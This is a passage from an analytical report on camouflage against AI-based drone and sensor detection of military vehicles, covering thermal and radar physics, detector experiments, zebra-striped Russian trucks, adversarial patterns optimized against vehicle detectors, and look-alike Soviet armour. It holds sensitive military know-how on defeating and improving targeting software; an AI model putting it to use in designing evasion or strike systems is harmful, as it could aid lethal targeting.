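where ε is the emissivity, *T* the surface's real temperature and *T*ₛ the temperature of whatever it reflects, usually the sky, all in kelvins. Take an engine deck at 57 °C under a sky that radiates like a surface at −3 °C. Ordinary paint has an emissivity of around 0.95, and the deck then appears to be at about 55 °C. Under a metallic film with an emissivity of 0.2, it appears to be at 12 °C, close to grass at 15 °C. On a clear night the sky may radiate like a surface at −43 °C. The same film then appears to be at −13 °C, and the tank shows up as a cold patch on warm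 ground. The film also sheds less heat, so the vehicle under it gets hotter.

Radar covers have to absorb the signal or scatter it away from the receiver. *Ultra-Broadband Microwave Absorption and Programmable Multispectral Camouflage Enabled by Neural-Network-Driven Impedance-Gradient Metadevices* (2026) gives the relevant range as 2 to 18 gigahertz, or wavelengths of 15 to 1.7 centimeters. The simplest absorber is a thin resistive sheet held a quarter of a wavelength in front of metal, so that the reflections from the sheet and the metal cancel. The gap would have to be about 4 millimeters at 18 gigahertz and almost 4 centimeters at 2 gigahertz, so a single thin layer can't cover the whole range. Radar-scattering nets contain conductive fibers that spread the signal in many directions.

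These requirements conflict. A continuous metallic film that hides heat is also a good radar reflector, and a thick radar absorber can trap heat.

### The most revealing band changes with the background

*Measuring and Predicting Sensor Performance for Camouflage Detection in Multispectral Imagery* (Hupel and Stütz, 2023) tested camouflage detection from a drone in spring, summer and autumn at the test site of Germany's military university in Munich. The targets were nets, tarps, artificial turf, an artificial hedge, a fleece and four people in uniform, each on a background of similar color. The drone photographed them from directly above in blue, green, red, near infrared, thermal infrared and the "red edge", a narrow band between red and near infrared. The dataset has 853 scenes at 10 centimeters per pixel.

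Their measure of how visible a target is in a band, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, is

TVI = (μ_T − μ_B)² (1 − 2σ_T)² (1 − 2σ_B)²,

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation of the pixel values, for the target (T) and the background (B). If the averages are 0.6 and 0.4 and both standard deviations are 0.1, the index is 0.016. If both standard deviations are 0.2, it drops to 0.005. The contrast between the averages is the same, but varied texture has cut the index to about a third.

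Hupel and Stütz ranked the bands for each group of targets by their typical position across the scenes.

| Targets | Most revealing | Second | Least revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Near infrared | Thermal | Red |
| Gray | Near infrared | Blue | Thermal |
| Yellow | Red | Blue | Near infrared |

Near infrared was the best band for green and gray targets and the worst for yellow ones. Thermal was second best for green targets and worst for gray ones. Even among targets of the same color, the best band varied from scene to scene. Software that used only the visible image to pick three of the six bands included the most revealing one about 84% of the time.

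A drone with several cameras therefore has a better chance against any one cover than a drone with only a thermal camera. But the index measures contrast, which may help a detector find an object without helping it identify the vehicle. The thermal results also may not hold for a recently driven tank, because the targets were covers and people, with no warm engine underneath.

### The TNO camouflage experiment

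The most direct public test of recognition under camouflage is the September 2026 experiment by Stein and colleagues at TNO. They started with a version of GroundingDINO, a detector already trained on large general image collections, and trained it further on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types. They then tested it on web photographs of seven of those types: the Leopard 2, M1A2 and T-90 tanks, the CV90 infantry fighting vehicle, the PzH 2000 and M109 howitzers, and the Fennek, a wheeled reconnaissance vehicle. The uncamouflaged test had 190 pictures and the camouflaged one 303, of which 93 showed foliage, 141 netting and 69 multispectral covers. The multispectral pictures included only the Fennek, M1A2, CV90 and Leopard 2.

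By the stricter version of mAP, the detector scored 86.6 on the uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on the camouflaged ones.

The researchers tried to narrow the gap without training the detector on any real camouflage. They used two image editors, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2, to add covers to the training photographs while leaving the vehicle and the scene unchanged. As a crude comparison, they drew black bars across 20% to 40% of each picture. Most of the detectors trained on a mix of 25% altered and 75% original images. The table gives mAP averaged over three training runs.

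| Altered images in training | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars, 25% | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux, 25% | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen, 25% | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Tuned Qwen, 25% | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| Tuned Qwen, 50% | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

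Training on Qwen's edits recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost to camouflage, and black bars recovered 5.8. So a good part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles, even when the covering was unrealistic. Using more altered images did not give better results. A detector trained only on Qwen's edits scored 54.9 on camouflaged vehicles, slightly worse than one that had never seen camouflage, and one trained only on Flux's edits scored 30.0. The researchers think the detector had learned to rely on traces that the editor leaves in an image.

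Neither editor helped with multispectral covers until the researchers tuned Qwen on examples. They had 14 photographs of vehicles under real multispectral covers but none of the same vehicles uncovered, so they had Qwen remove the covers and used the results as the "before" pictures. After this tuning, the detector scored 79.8 with half the training images altered.

This is weaker evidence for tuning than it seems. Putting black bars in half the training images gave a score of 77.3 on the same covers, with a standard deviation of 5.5 between runs, so the results don't show which method is better. The mix that was best for multispectral covers also scored only 62.9 on foliage, compared with 74.2 for untuned Qwen, so an army that expected its enemy to use branches would have had reason to choose a different one.

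### What the experiment leaves open

Because the photographs are mostly close-ups from the ground, the experiment doesn't test whether a cover would keep a drone at altitude from noticing the vehicle. The test set is also small, with 69 multispectral pictures, or about 17 per type. The standard deviations show how much results vary between training runs, not how much they would change with other photographs. The researchers tested only one detector and chose which saved version to use by its score on uncamouflaged pictures. They chose the 25% mix after seeing results on the camouflaged test set, which probably inflates its score a little.

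The experiment also can't show whether the detector's confidence scores would have warned an operator of errors, because the researchers report mAP but no rejection rate. Suppose the detector labels a Leopard 2 under a net as an M1A2. The Leopard counts as missed in mAP whether or not the score was high enough for the operator to see the wrong name. A high-scoring error also lowers the precision for the M1A2, but the published averages don't show how often that happened. The drop in mAP from 86.6 to 56.8 could mean that the detector often named vehicles wrongly with high confidence, that it became properly unsure, or that it drew less accurate boxes around vehicles whose edges were hidden.

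The researchers could report the answer without new photographs by choosing a threshold on the uncamouflaged vehicles, applying it to the camouflaged ones, and counting correct names, wrong names and rejections.

### Broken outlines and changed texture

Foliage lowered the detector's performance by 32.5 points, netting by 26.2 and multispectral covers by 11.2. Stein and colleagues attribute the difference to shape. Branches and hanging nets break up the silhouette and hide the edges that a detector uses. The multispectral covers in the photographs change the surface but mostly follow the vehicle's contours, so the barrel and the corners of the turret remain recognizable.

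Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2018 that image networks trained on a large general photo collection relied more on texture than on shape, which is a reason to expect the opposite. But texture helps only if it differs between classes, and tanks and howitzers have much the same painted steel. To tell a Leopard 2 from an M1A2, a detector has to use the shape of the turret and the arrangement of the wheels, which are the parts that branches hide. The earlier TNO study of artificial covering fits this explanation, since scattered streaks and dots, which resemble leaves more than walls, usually did the most harm.

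Part of the difference may come from the choice of vehicles, though. All seven types except the Fennek have tracks and a turret with a gun. The Fennek is one of seven classes in the foliage and netting tests but one of four in the multispectral test. If the detector scored 95 on the Fennek under any cover and 50 on every other type, the average would be 56 over seven classes and 61 over four. The multispectral covers would then appear to lower the score by about 5 points less, even if they were just as effective. A fair comparison would use the same four types for all three kinds of cover.

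The photographs are also ordinary color pictures, so they don't test multispectral covers at the other wavelengths they are designed for. The result shows only that these covers do less to disguise a vehicle's type in visible light. The order could be reversed in thermal images, since a plain cloth net may do little to hide a hot engine.

### Cameras on drones

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, come closer to what a drone sees. They mounted three cameras on a drone, one each for near infrared, heat and the polarization of visible light, which depends on how smooth a surface is and what it is made of. The targets were scale models in five classes: metal tanks, plastic tanks, metal missile vehicles, plastic missile vehicles and a jeep. They photographed the models among vegetation, on bare ground and near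 buildings, and trained a separate YOLO detector for each camera. The table gives mAP at an overlap of 0.5, with precision and recall, all in percent.

| Input | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization | 77.2 | 91.7 | 61.6 |
| Near infrared | 75.7 | 92.3 | 58.6 |
| Thermal | 73.1 | 87.3 | 52.2 |
| All three, stacked in one network | 78.3 | 92.1 | 63.6 |
| All three, separate networks that vote | 82.7 | 89.9 | 70.4 |

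In the voting system, a detection counts if at least two networks put the same class in the same place, or if one network alone gives it a score above 0.75. This left precision about the same but raised recall well above that of any single camera, presumably because a cover that hid a vehicle from one camera often failed against another. Matching detections by location is hard because the three lenses see the scene from slightly different positions. Without a step that enlarges small boxes to allow for this, the system scored 26.0.

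The thermal camera did worst, but this is little evidence of how well covers hide heat, because its pixels are much coarser. Based on the cameras' focal lengths and pixel sizes, a metal tank that fills about 34 by 34 pixels in the polarization image fills only about 12 by 12 in the thermal one. The paper also gives 73.8 for polarization alone in another comparison, so gaps of a few points between single cameras don't mean much.

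In one scene the thermal detector missed a metal tank. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the low emissivity of metal, typically 0.05 to 0.3, the same effect as the metallic film in the calculation above. Real tanks are painted, and paint emits heat well. They also have engines, which the models presumably lacked, so a real tank that has been running should be easier to find in thermal images than these results suggest. Training and testing used the same five kinds of target, so the experiment measures how well detectors find camouflaged objects they have trained on, while TNO's measures what happens with covers the detector has never seen.

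Disagreement in the vote could also serve as a warning. If the thermal network detects a tank and the near-infrared network detects nothing, that mismatch is a reason to withhold identification, and a single confidence score would not reveal it. Wang and colleagues didn't test this on unknown vehicles, and three networks trained on the same short list might well give the same wrong name.

Thermal detectors can lose accuracy on unfamiliar footage even when vehicles aren't camouflaged. At TNO, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues trained one on thermal drone footage of ordinary road traffic from three datasets (*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, 2026). It scored 63.3 mAP on new images from those datasets, 50.8 on a fourth dataset with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on a fifth, filmed from only 5 to 20 meters up. When they added real thermal images from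 the fourth and fifth datasets to the training set, the scores on those two datasets rose to 67.5 and 52.3.

Heat was only part of the difference. Adding grayscale versions of color photographs from the new datasets raised the scores by 8.5 and 8.1 points, although these contain no temperature information. Evidently the detector also lacked enough training on the viewpoints and vehicle sizes in those datasets. Eker and colleagues point out that a color photograph doesn't determine what the thermal image will look like, since that depends on whether the engine has been running and how warm the road is. Thermal training pictures of covered tanks would therefore be harder to make with an image editor than TNO's color ones.

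Some studies of "thermal" images contain no heat data. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) reports an mAP of 68.0 on thermal drone images of military objects, but these were ordinary photographs turned gray and then colored so that bright areas looked hot. A white truck would look warm and a black one cold, whatever their actual temperatures. The plain gray versions scored 60.3 and hold almost the same information, so the 7.7-point difference has nothing to do with temperature. No public study appears to have measured detection or naming of real camouflaged military vehicles with a thermal camera on a drone.

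### The claim about vehicles under trees

Lenta.ru's *Влияние дронов с ИИ на маскировку в зоне СВО оценили* (August 20, 2026) reported that drones with AI could find vehicles under tree canopy. It attributed the claim to a single Telegram channel, Voennaya Khronika ("Military Chronicle"), which was commenting on footage of a strike on a Ukrainian HMMWV, an American-made light armored vehicle, that carried a RAK-SA-12 rocket launcher. The channel wrote that the software no longer needs a full silhouette and can combine fragments of the vehicle's structure, movement and changes between video frames. It concluded that hiding in a forest works against human eyes but not against "smart optics".

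The Russian defense ministry had described what appears to be the same strike two days earlier, without mentioning AI. According to RT's *Расчёты БПЛА ВС России поразили военную технику ВСУ в Сумской области* (2026), aerial reconnaissance in Ukraine's Sumy region saw the HMMWV moving. Soldiers took a closer look, identified the launcher and passed on the coordinates, and FPV drones and Molniya fixed-wing drones destroyed the vehicle. In this account, people recognized the vehicle, and they first noticed it because it moved, which makes anything under trees much easier to spot. RT's *Российские военные уничтожили американский HMMWV ВСУ в Сумской области* (2026) reported a separate strike on a well-camouflaged HMMWV, buggy and quad bike in a forest in the same region, citing a drone crew's commander who credited the crew with finding them.

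Software might still have helped. In September, Скубей (2026) reported for RT in *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, had said Russia already had autonomous AI-guided drones, including a new version of the Molniya. The ministry didn't specify which version it had used. But even an AI-guided Molniya could have flown to coordinates people had supplied and needed software only for the last part of the flight.

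The channel's method is plausible. A camera above a forest sees the ground only through gaps in the leaves, and the gaps shift as the drone moves. If each view has an independent 20% chance of exposing a given part of a vehicle, the chance that ten views expose it at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Software that aligned and combined the frames could in principle assemble an image of a vehicle that no single frame shows in full. However, neighboring frames are far from independent, and dense summer foliage may leave no gaps.

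Footage of successful strikes can't show how often software finds vehicles hidden under trees, because armies publish clips of the vehicles their drones found and not of the ones they missed. An army could measure this by parking vehicles under trees at known locations, then counting how many the software detects and how many bushes it mistakes for vehicles.

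## Painted and computed patterns meant to confuse machine vision

Nets and branches hide a vehicle from both people and software. In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks painted in bold black and white began to circulate on Telegram and X. The paint makes a truck easier for a person to notice, but Russian military bloggers wrote that it was meant to confuse the software in Ukrainian drones. There is no sign that anyone computed these patterns to defeat a particular model. Researchers do compute such patterns, and have tested some on vehicles photographed from above.

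### The striped trucks

Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* reports that Defense Express wrote on May 30 about a KamAZ truck with contrasting geometric stripes. By June 1, TWZ had pictures of KamAZ and Ural heavy trucks in two patterns, one of broadly straight zebra stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. Both patterns covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tires. The pictures don't show whether the painters put white over a layer of black or directly onto the dark green base color.

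A few photographs can't show how many trucks the army painted or whether a headquarters ordered the paint. SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era ‘Dazzle’ Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks* (2026) listed the location of the photographed KamAZ as unknown.

The zebra stripes on Russian trucks are probably meant to confuse drones, though this is inferred from strong evidence rather than confirmed. Ukraine had stepped up drone strikes on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometers behind the front. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026) cites a count by the open-source project Oko Gora of more than 60 trucks burned on two highways in three weeks of May. One Russian blogger captioned a photograph "An attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones", and another said the pattern was aimed at the Hornet, a US-made attack drone. James Patton Rogers,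 a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, told France 24 that the reason was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting" (article republished in full as Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, 2026).

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes a truck out of distribution. Geert De Cubber, the Belgian robotics specialist, said a model could easily have learned to rely on the forest-green paint and "Z" symbol in pictures of Russian vehicles. Stripes cover both the green paint and the symbol. If the patterns are missing from the drone's database, De Cubber said, they would "certainly have an effect on the performance of the detector".

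Neither of them described a test on Ukrainian software, and a pattern being out of distribution doesn't determine how large its effect is. High-contrast stripes may even help the detector find the truck, because they stand out against a dusty road. The detector might then draw a box around the truck more readily but classify it with less confidence. The result would depend on what the drone does with an object it has detected but can't classify.

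A spokesman for Brave1, Ukraine's defense innovation agency, told RFE/RL that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that the Ukrainian side was continuously adapting, but declined to discuss specifics. The spokesman added that a human always authorizes a strike. These comments don't establish whether the stripes work, which the agency may not want Russia to know.

Nobody has published a measurement of how well painted stripes hide trucks from machine vision. Measuring this would require comparing the shares of striped and plain trucks that drones found on the same roads in the same weeks, counting only flights where software did the searching. Video of a burning striped truck shows that a drone hit it, but not whether the paint had hidden it from other drones.

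### Reasons to doubt the paint

The most obvious objection is that people see through the paint at once. Humphreys said that a human can easily detect the disguise, and TWZ notes that it is useful only where no Ukrainian is watching, even through a remote camera. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, as saying on June 3, "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as". This is a commander's assurance on army television, and it could be true even if the stripes defeated all software, because Kolesnyk's pilots could still steer by hand.

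The paint therefore matters mainly when software searches for targets without a person watching. Once an operator has picked a truck, the drone only has to follow it and doesn't need to recognize it as a truck. Stripes may well make the truck easier to follow, since tracking software benefits from strong contrast.

Russian bloggers also had doubts. The channel Military Informant wrote that the stripes were unlikely to affect the algorithms in current attack drones, but that only practice would show whether they did. The channel Two Majors reported that Perplexity, Gemini and Grok had all easily identified the truck and detected its camouflage.

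That informal test shows that the picture still holds enough information to identify a truck, but it doesn't show much about drones. The chatbots run very large models on remote servers, while a small detector on a drone has to work from a few dozen pixels in a fraction of a second. The channel also presumably gave the chatbots one of the clear photographs in circulation, and those that can search the web might have found posts about the trucks.

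Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that dazzle paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on heat. Khomenko, citing Defense Express, reported that paint wouldn't affect thermal sensors at all, which is a slight overstatement. Black and white paints emit heat about equally well, so the stripes should disappear in a thermal image at night. In strong sun, however, black paint absorbs far more energy, and the black stripes on a parked truck could easily become 10 °C warmer than the white ones. The stripes would then appear in the thermal image, though the hot engine and exhaust would remain visible. Nick Reynolds, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), listed further unknowns in the institute's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), including how a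 drone combines images from its cameras and whether the paint itself reduces the heat signature.

The stripes also become less effective with distance. If they are 30 centimeters wide and one pixel covers 5 centimeters of the truck, each stripe is six pixels across. From ten times as far away, a pixel covers 50 centimeters, so black and white average out to gray. The image then shows a gray truck of ordinary shape, which may be no harder for the software to recognize than a dusty one.

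The paint could itself identify a vehicle as Russian, as cages could, for as long as only Russia uses it. A developer could retrain a detector on the stripes, but this would help only until the pattern changed, and the swirls suggest that it was already changing. Marijan warned that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may start flagging whatever resembles it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or a print on a building.

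Nearly all the coverage calls the paint on the trucks "dazzle camouflage", after a scheme the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917 to make it hard for a submarine officer at a periscope to judge a ship's range and heading. A detector doesn't estimate a truck's heading to identify it, so dazzle's success or failure at sea isn't evidence of whether the paint works on trucks.

### Tires on bombers

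In August 2023, tires began to appear on the wings and bodies of parked Russian bombers and strike aircraft. A satellite image from August 28 shows a Tu-95MS at Engels air base with tires on its wings and the top of its fuselage. TWZ suggested early on that the tires were meant to confuse missiles and drones that find targets by matching images.

TWZ regards a 2024 remark by Schuyler Moore, then US Central Command's technology chief, as confirmation. Moore called the tires a "classic unclassified example" in a wider discussion of AI models and data. This is better evidence than any available on the trucks, because Moore was in a position to know of tests. But Moore named no models, gave no error rates, and discussed the tires' effect on software rather than Russian crews' reasons for putting them there.

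The bomber case also differs technically. An image-matching seeker compares the camera's view with a stored picture of the target or its surroundings, and needs no list of classes. Tires would hurt it by making the target look different from that picture. The models Moore described are meant to recognize planes in general. Tires can disturb them too, but a fresh satellite picture would help only the seeker.

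RFE/RL also reports that Russia has painted outlines of submarines and aircraft on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. Russia has painted shading on warships in Crimea to break up their silhouettes. All of these patterns rely on a guess about which features software uses to recognize targets.

### Patterns optimized against a detector

Researchers compute an adversarial pattern by placing it on a vehicle in a simulated image, running a detector on the image, and repeatedly adjusting the pattern to lower the detector's score. The review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) credits Zhang and colleagues with the first such camouflage for a whole vehicle. They trained one network to imitate both a driving simulator and the detector, then searched for the pattern that got the lowest score from this network.

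A pattern tuned to a single photograph tends to fail as soon as the camera moves. The usual objective therefore averages over many views:

minimize over δ: average over θ of *s*(*x*(δ, θ)).

Here δ is the pattern, θ is one combination of viewing angle, distance and lighting, *x*(δ, θ) is the resulting image, and *s* is the detector's score for the vehicle in it. Suppose one pattern lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.05 in one view and leaves it at 0.9 in nine others, for an average of 0.815. A second pattern that lowers the score to 0.4 in all ten views is better under this objective, although it never brings the score as low as 0.05.

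The average covers only the simulated conditions. A real pattern also has to remain effective despite printing, weather, and a camera that blurs fine detail. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, by Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), notes that most published evidence for attacks on aerial systems is digital, with printing and photographing the pattern treated as an implementation detail.

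### Physical tests from above

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested printed patterns with real cars. They optimized the patterns against a YOLOv3 detector trained on overhead pictures of cars, then put them on a car's roof or on the ground around it. They filmed from about 40 meters, and from about 60 meters by drone, and measured the detector's objectness score.

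In simulation, patterns around the car worked best, cutting the objectness score by up to 85.5% on average. Outdoors, the roof pattern was more effective, reducing the score to between 19.7% and 34.3% of its normal value. A car that normally scored 0.9 would then score between 0.18 and 0.31, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector would still find the car some of the time but would also raise more false alarms elsewhere.

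This is a large effect on a real vehicle at drone distances. Woo and Lee assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, including its internal parameters, so the result is close to the attacker's best case. They describe it as an upper bound on vulnerability. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, so newer detectors might respond differently.

Shrestha and colleagues got a much weaker result. They optimized printable decals for the flat top of a vehicle against one detector and one segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They then tested the decals under thirteen conditions, including six conventional segmentation models and four detectors, most of which they had not used in the optimization. In every test they also measured the effect of a control decal of the same size.

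Most of the apparent success against detectors came from the mere presence of a decal. The computed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points over the control on any of the four detectors. It did better against some of the segmentation models. The most effective version of the decal varied by model.

Shrestha and colleagues detected no transfer to the physical world with printed decals and put the success rate at no more than 13.3%. This is consistent with the 12.1% predicted in simulation. Zero successes in 21 independent trials would give a limit of 13.3% at 95% confidence, and if the true rate were 12.1%, 21 straight failures would still happen about 7% of the time. The researchers say the test was underpowered in some conditions.

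Tests on scale models have produced higher success rates. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes wrapping a 1:18 factory model of a vehicle in a printed film and photographing it from many angles and distances. The pattern succeeded 65.7%, 72.8% and 70.6% of the time against three families of detector. These rates were lower than in simulation, and the paper attributes the gap mainly to mismatches between the simulated and real scenes. In simulation, a pattern optimized for an SUV kept most of its effect on a sports car and a minibus.

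*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for its attack, but from so few pictures that the researchers considered average precision unreliable. They projected backgrounds onto small scenes with 3D-printed vehicles 18 centimeters long. The detector missed some vehicles entirely and gave others confidence scores below 0.71, which counted as successes for the attack because the detection threshold was 0.806. At the more common threshold of 0.5, a vehicle scoring 0.7 would count as detected.

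An earlier study, *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), put printed patterns on 1:24 models of an Audi, about 20 centimeters long. Its simulated tests covered the full circle around the car in two-degree steps, at eight camera elevations from 0 to 60 degrees. These angles cover the views from a mast or a low drone well, but not the view from directly overhead.

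The scale-model results and the decal result are hard to compare. A film around the whole body changes far more of the picture than a decal on one panel, and a model on a table gives the camera a sharper view than a truck under a drone's flight path usually does. Most important, a raw success rate includes vehicles that any strange wrapping would have hidden. Only a control can separate that effect from the effect of the specific pattern, and in the decal study the control accounted for most of the effect on detectors.

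Older outdoor tests also gave conflicting results. According to the review by Shrestha and colleagues, Du and colleagues found that patterns on and near real cars did transfer to an overhead detector. Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the attack was substantially harder than earlier work had suggested. Den Hollander and colleagues found that patches meant to hide vehicles from an aerial detector became less effective with distance. The safest reading is that computed patterns can work on a vehicle seen from a drone when their makers know the detector, and that the effect is smaller, sometimes too small to measure, when they don't.

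No public test appears to have used a military vehicle. *VFACamou* (2026) deals with soldiers' clothing, but it notes that computed patterns tend to be conspicuous to people. A truck painted with one would also stand out to human observers, like a striped truck.

### Unfamiliar patterns and optimized ones

Painters of striped trucks only have to guess that the drone's software wasn't trained on them, but computing an optimized pattern requires a model to optimize it against. An attacker with a copy of the detector can use it directly, as Woo and Lee did. Otherwise, the attacker has to use a substitute and hope the pattern also works against the real detector.

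An army at war usually has only a substitute for the enemy's detector to design patterns against. It might recover the software from a captured drone, but the enemy can replace that software before the army has repainted its vehicles. Different drones also carry different models, and in the decal tests the effect was uneven across models that do the same job. Stripes may have little effect, but they don't have to be designed for one detector, because models trained on ordinary trucks were trained on images without stripes.

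The two kinds of pattern also change the classifier's scores differently. The table uses invented logits for a classifier with three classes: truck, bus and tank.

| Truck | Logits (truck, bus, tank) | Top class | Highest softmax value | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green | 6, 2, 1 | truck | 0.976 | 6.02 |
| Painted in stripes | 3, 2, 1 | truck | 0.665 | 3.41 |
| Pattern optimized to hide it | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | truck | 0.452 | 1.79 |
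| Pattern optimized to pass as a bus | 1, 8, 0 | bus | 0.999 | 8.00 |

Stripes remove some of the evidence for "truck" without adding much for anything else, so the score drops. If it falls to between 50% and 70%, software with a 50% threshold still reports a truck, while software with a 70% threshold returns "unknown", which is a usable warning if the drone passes it on to a person. TWZ describes the hoped-for effect similarly, as a truck that fails to reach the certainty needed for a strike.

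This drop isn't guaranteed, because an unfamiliar pattern can also push the features toward a wrong class by accident, as with the unknown vehicle that scored 0.991 as a tank in the earlier example. Since the pattern wasn't designed to produce that class, the outcome varies with the model, the angle and the paint job.

A pattern optimized to hide a vehicle is meant to lower the score in as many views as possible. This resembles the striped truck taken further, but the consequence is worse in a detector. If the objectness score falls far enough, the detector draws no box, so a rejection threshold has nothing to flag. The physical vehicle tests measured this kind of failure. Woo and Lee state that their attack aims to reduce detection confidence, not to make the detector mistake a car for something else.

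A pattern optimized to make a vehicle pass as another class does the opposite and raises the score. In the table, the truck disguised as a bus scores higher than the plain truck on softmax, highest logit and energy. Any threshold strict enough to reject it would also reject the plain truck, and probably most real buses. Tuning the threshold more carefully doesn't help, because the pattern was computed to produce the evidence that the score measures.

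The best-known demonstration is a 3D-printed turtle. Anish Athalye and colleagues gave its shell a computed texture, and an image classifier labeled it a rifle in most of their photographs. Shrestha and colleagues credit this work with formalizing the average over views. A 2019 feature in MIT Technology Review raised the possibility that software in attack drones or satellite analysis could similarly detect things that aren't there. Athalye and colleagues had full access to the classifier and photographed the turtle at close range. No public test seems to have done the same with a full-size vehicle filmed from a drone, so confident misidentification of military vehicles remains a possibility supported by theory and tests on small objects.

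A distance score might catch some of these cases, because the disguised truck's features may point in the "bus" direction but lie far from those of any real bus. However, an attacker who knows about the score can optimize the pattern to fool both it and the classifier. A separate thermal detector is harder to fool, since a printed pattern has much less effect on where a truck is hot.

An ordinary disguise can also produce a confident wrong answer, with no computed pattern. On June 8, the monitoring project Krymskyi Veter reported a military Ural-4320 in northern Crimea, repainted and modified to look like a commercial dump truck, with a driver in civilian clothes. It still had military license plates, according to Khomenko in *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones*. A model trained on military and civilian trucks would probably label it civilian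 with a high score, because it looks like the civilian trucks in the training pictures. The image is in distribution, so none of the rejection methods has anything to detect. If developers respond by training drones to treat dump trucks as possible military vehicles, they put the drivers of real dump trucks at risk.

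## Vehicle types used by both sides

Much of the armor in the war between Russia and Ukraine came from the same Soviet factories. Both armies use T-64, T-72 and T-80 tanks, BMP-1 and BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles, BTR-80 and MT-LB personnel carriers, and 2S1 and 2S3 self-propelled howitzers. Some of these types look so alike that software confuses them. Because both sides use the same types, identifying a vehicle's type correctly isn't enough to tell which side it belongs to.

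### Features that separate the look-alikes

The T-64, T-72 and T-80 share a layout: a low hull, six road wheels on each side, a rounded turret in the middle and a 125 mm gun. Observers tell them apart mainly by the running gear and the exhaust. The T-72's wheels are 75 centimeters across and nearly touch, the T-80's are 67 centimeters across and unevenly spaced, and the T-64's are only about 55 centimeters across. The T-72's exhaust is on the left side of the hull above the track, while the other two tanks have theirs at the rear. Turret shape helps less than it once did, because the T-64BV, T-72AV and T-80BV all carry the same blocks of Kontakt-1 reactive armor.

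The last column of the table is an inference from the vehicles' dimensions, not a measurement.

| Vehicles | Main differences | What a distant drone may still resolve |
|---|---|---|
| T-64, T-72, T-80 | Wheel size and spacing, exhaust position | Exhaust position, in a thermal image with the engine running |
| BMP-1, BMP-2 | Small turret with a short 73 mm gun; wider turret with a long, thin 30 mm cannon | Turret width, barely |
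| BTR-80 and the older BTR-70 | Side doors, exhausts | Almost nothing |
| MT-LB, 2S1 | Tiny machine-gun turret at the front, six wheels; large howitzer turret at the rear, seven wheels | Turret size and position |
| 2S1, 2S3 | Seven wheels; six wheels, with a larger hull and a barrel that reaches well past it | Overall size, barrel overhang |

The T-72, T-80 and T-64 have wheels of different sizes, but the difference is hard to detect at low resolution. If a T-72's 6.9-meter hull fills 100 pixels of a video frame, each pixel covers about 7 centimeters, and the wheels of the T-72, T-80 and T-64 are about 11, 10 and 8 pixels across. After a detector shrinks the frame to a third of its width, they are 3.6, 3.2 and 2.7 pixels across, and the T-72's and T-80's wheels differ by less than half a pixel. A system that crops the tank from the original frame and gives the crop to a separate classifier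 keeps more of this detail, but only in a side view.

### Overlap in the loss records

Volunteers have documented the overlap on the open-source site Oryx, where Janovsky, Naalsio and colleagues (2022) keep a running list of Russian losses and Janovsky, naalsio26 and colleagues (2022) keep one of Ukrainian losses. Both lists include only equipment with photo or video evidence, so actual losses are higher. The table adds up their entries for two tank families as of mid-2026. Each loss total includes "captured" vehicles.

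| Tanks | Russian losses | Of which captured | Ukrainian losses | Of which captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All T-64s | 98 | 3 | 674 | 90 |
| All T-72s | 1,818 | 303 | 385 | 33 |
| T-72AV only | 28 | 4 | 86 | 8 |
| T-72B only | 365 | 64 | 60 | 6 |
| T-72B3 versions only | 796 | 187 | 0 | 0 |
| T-72s of unknown version | 225 | 3 | 46 | 0 |

In both lists, the analysts couldn't identify the version of about 12% of the T-72s. They could study each picture for as long as they liked, which a drone can't do. Most of the tanks they couldn't identify were wrecks, so the figure overstates how hard it is to identify intact ones.

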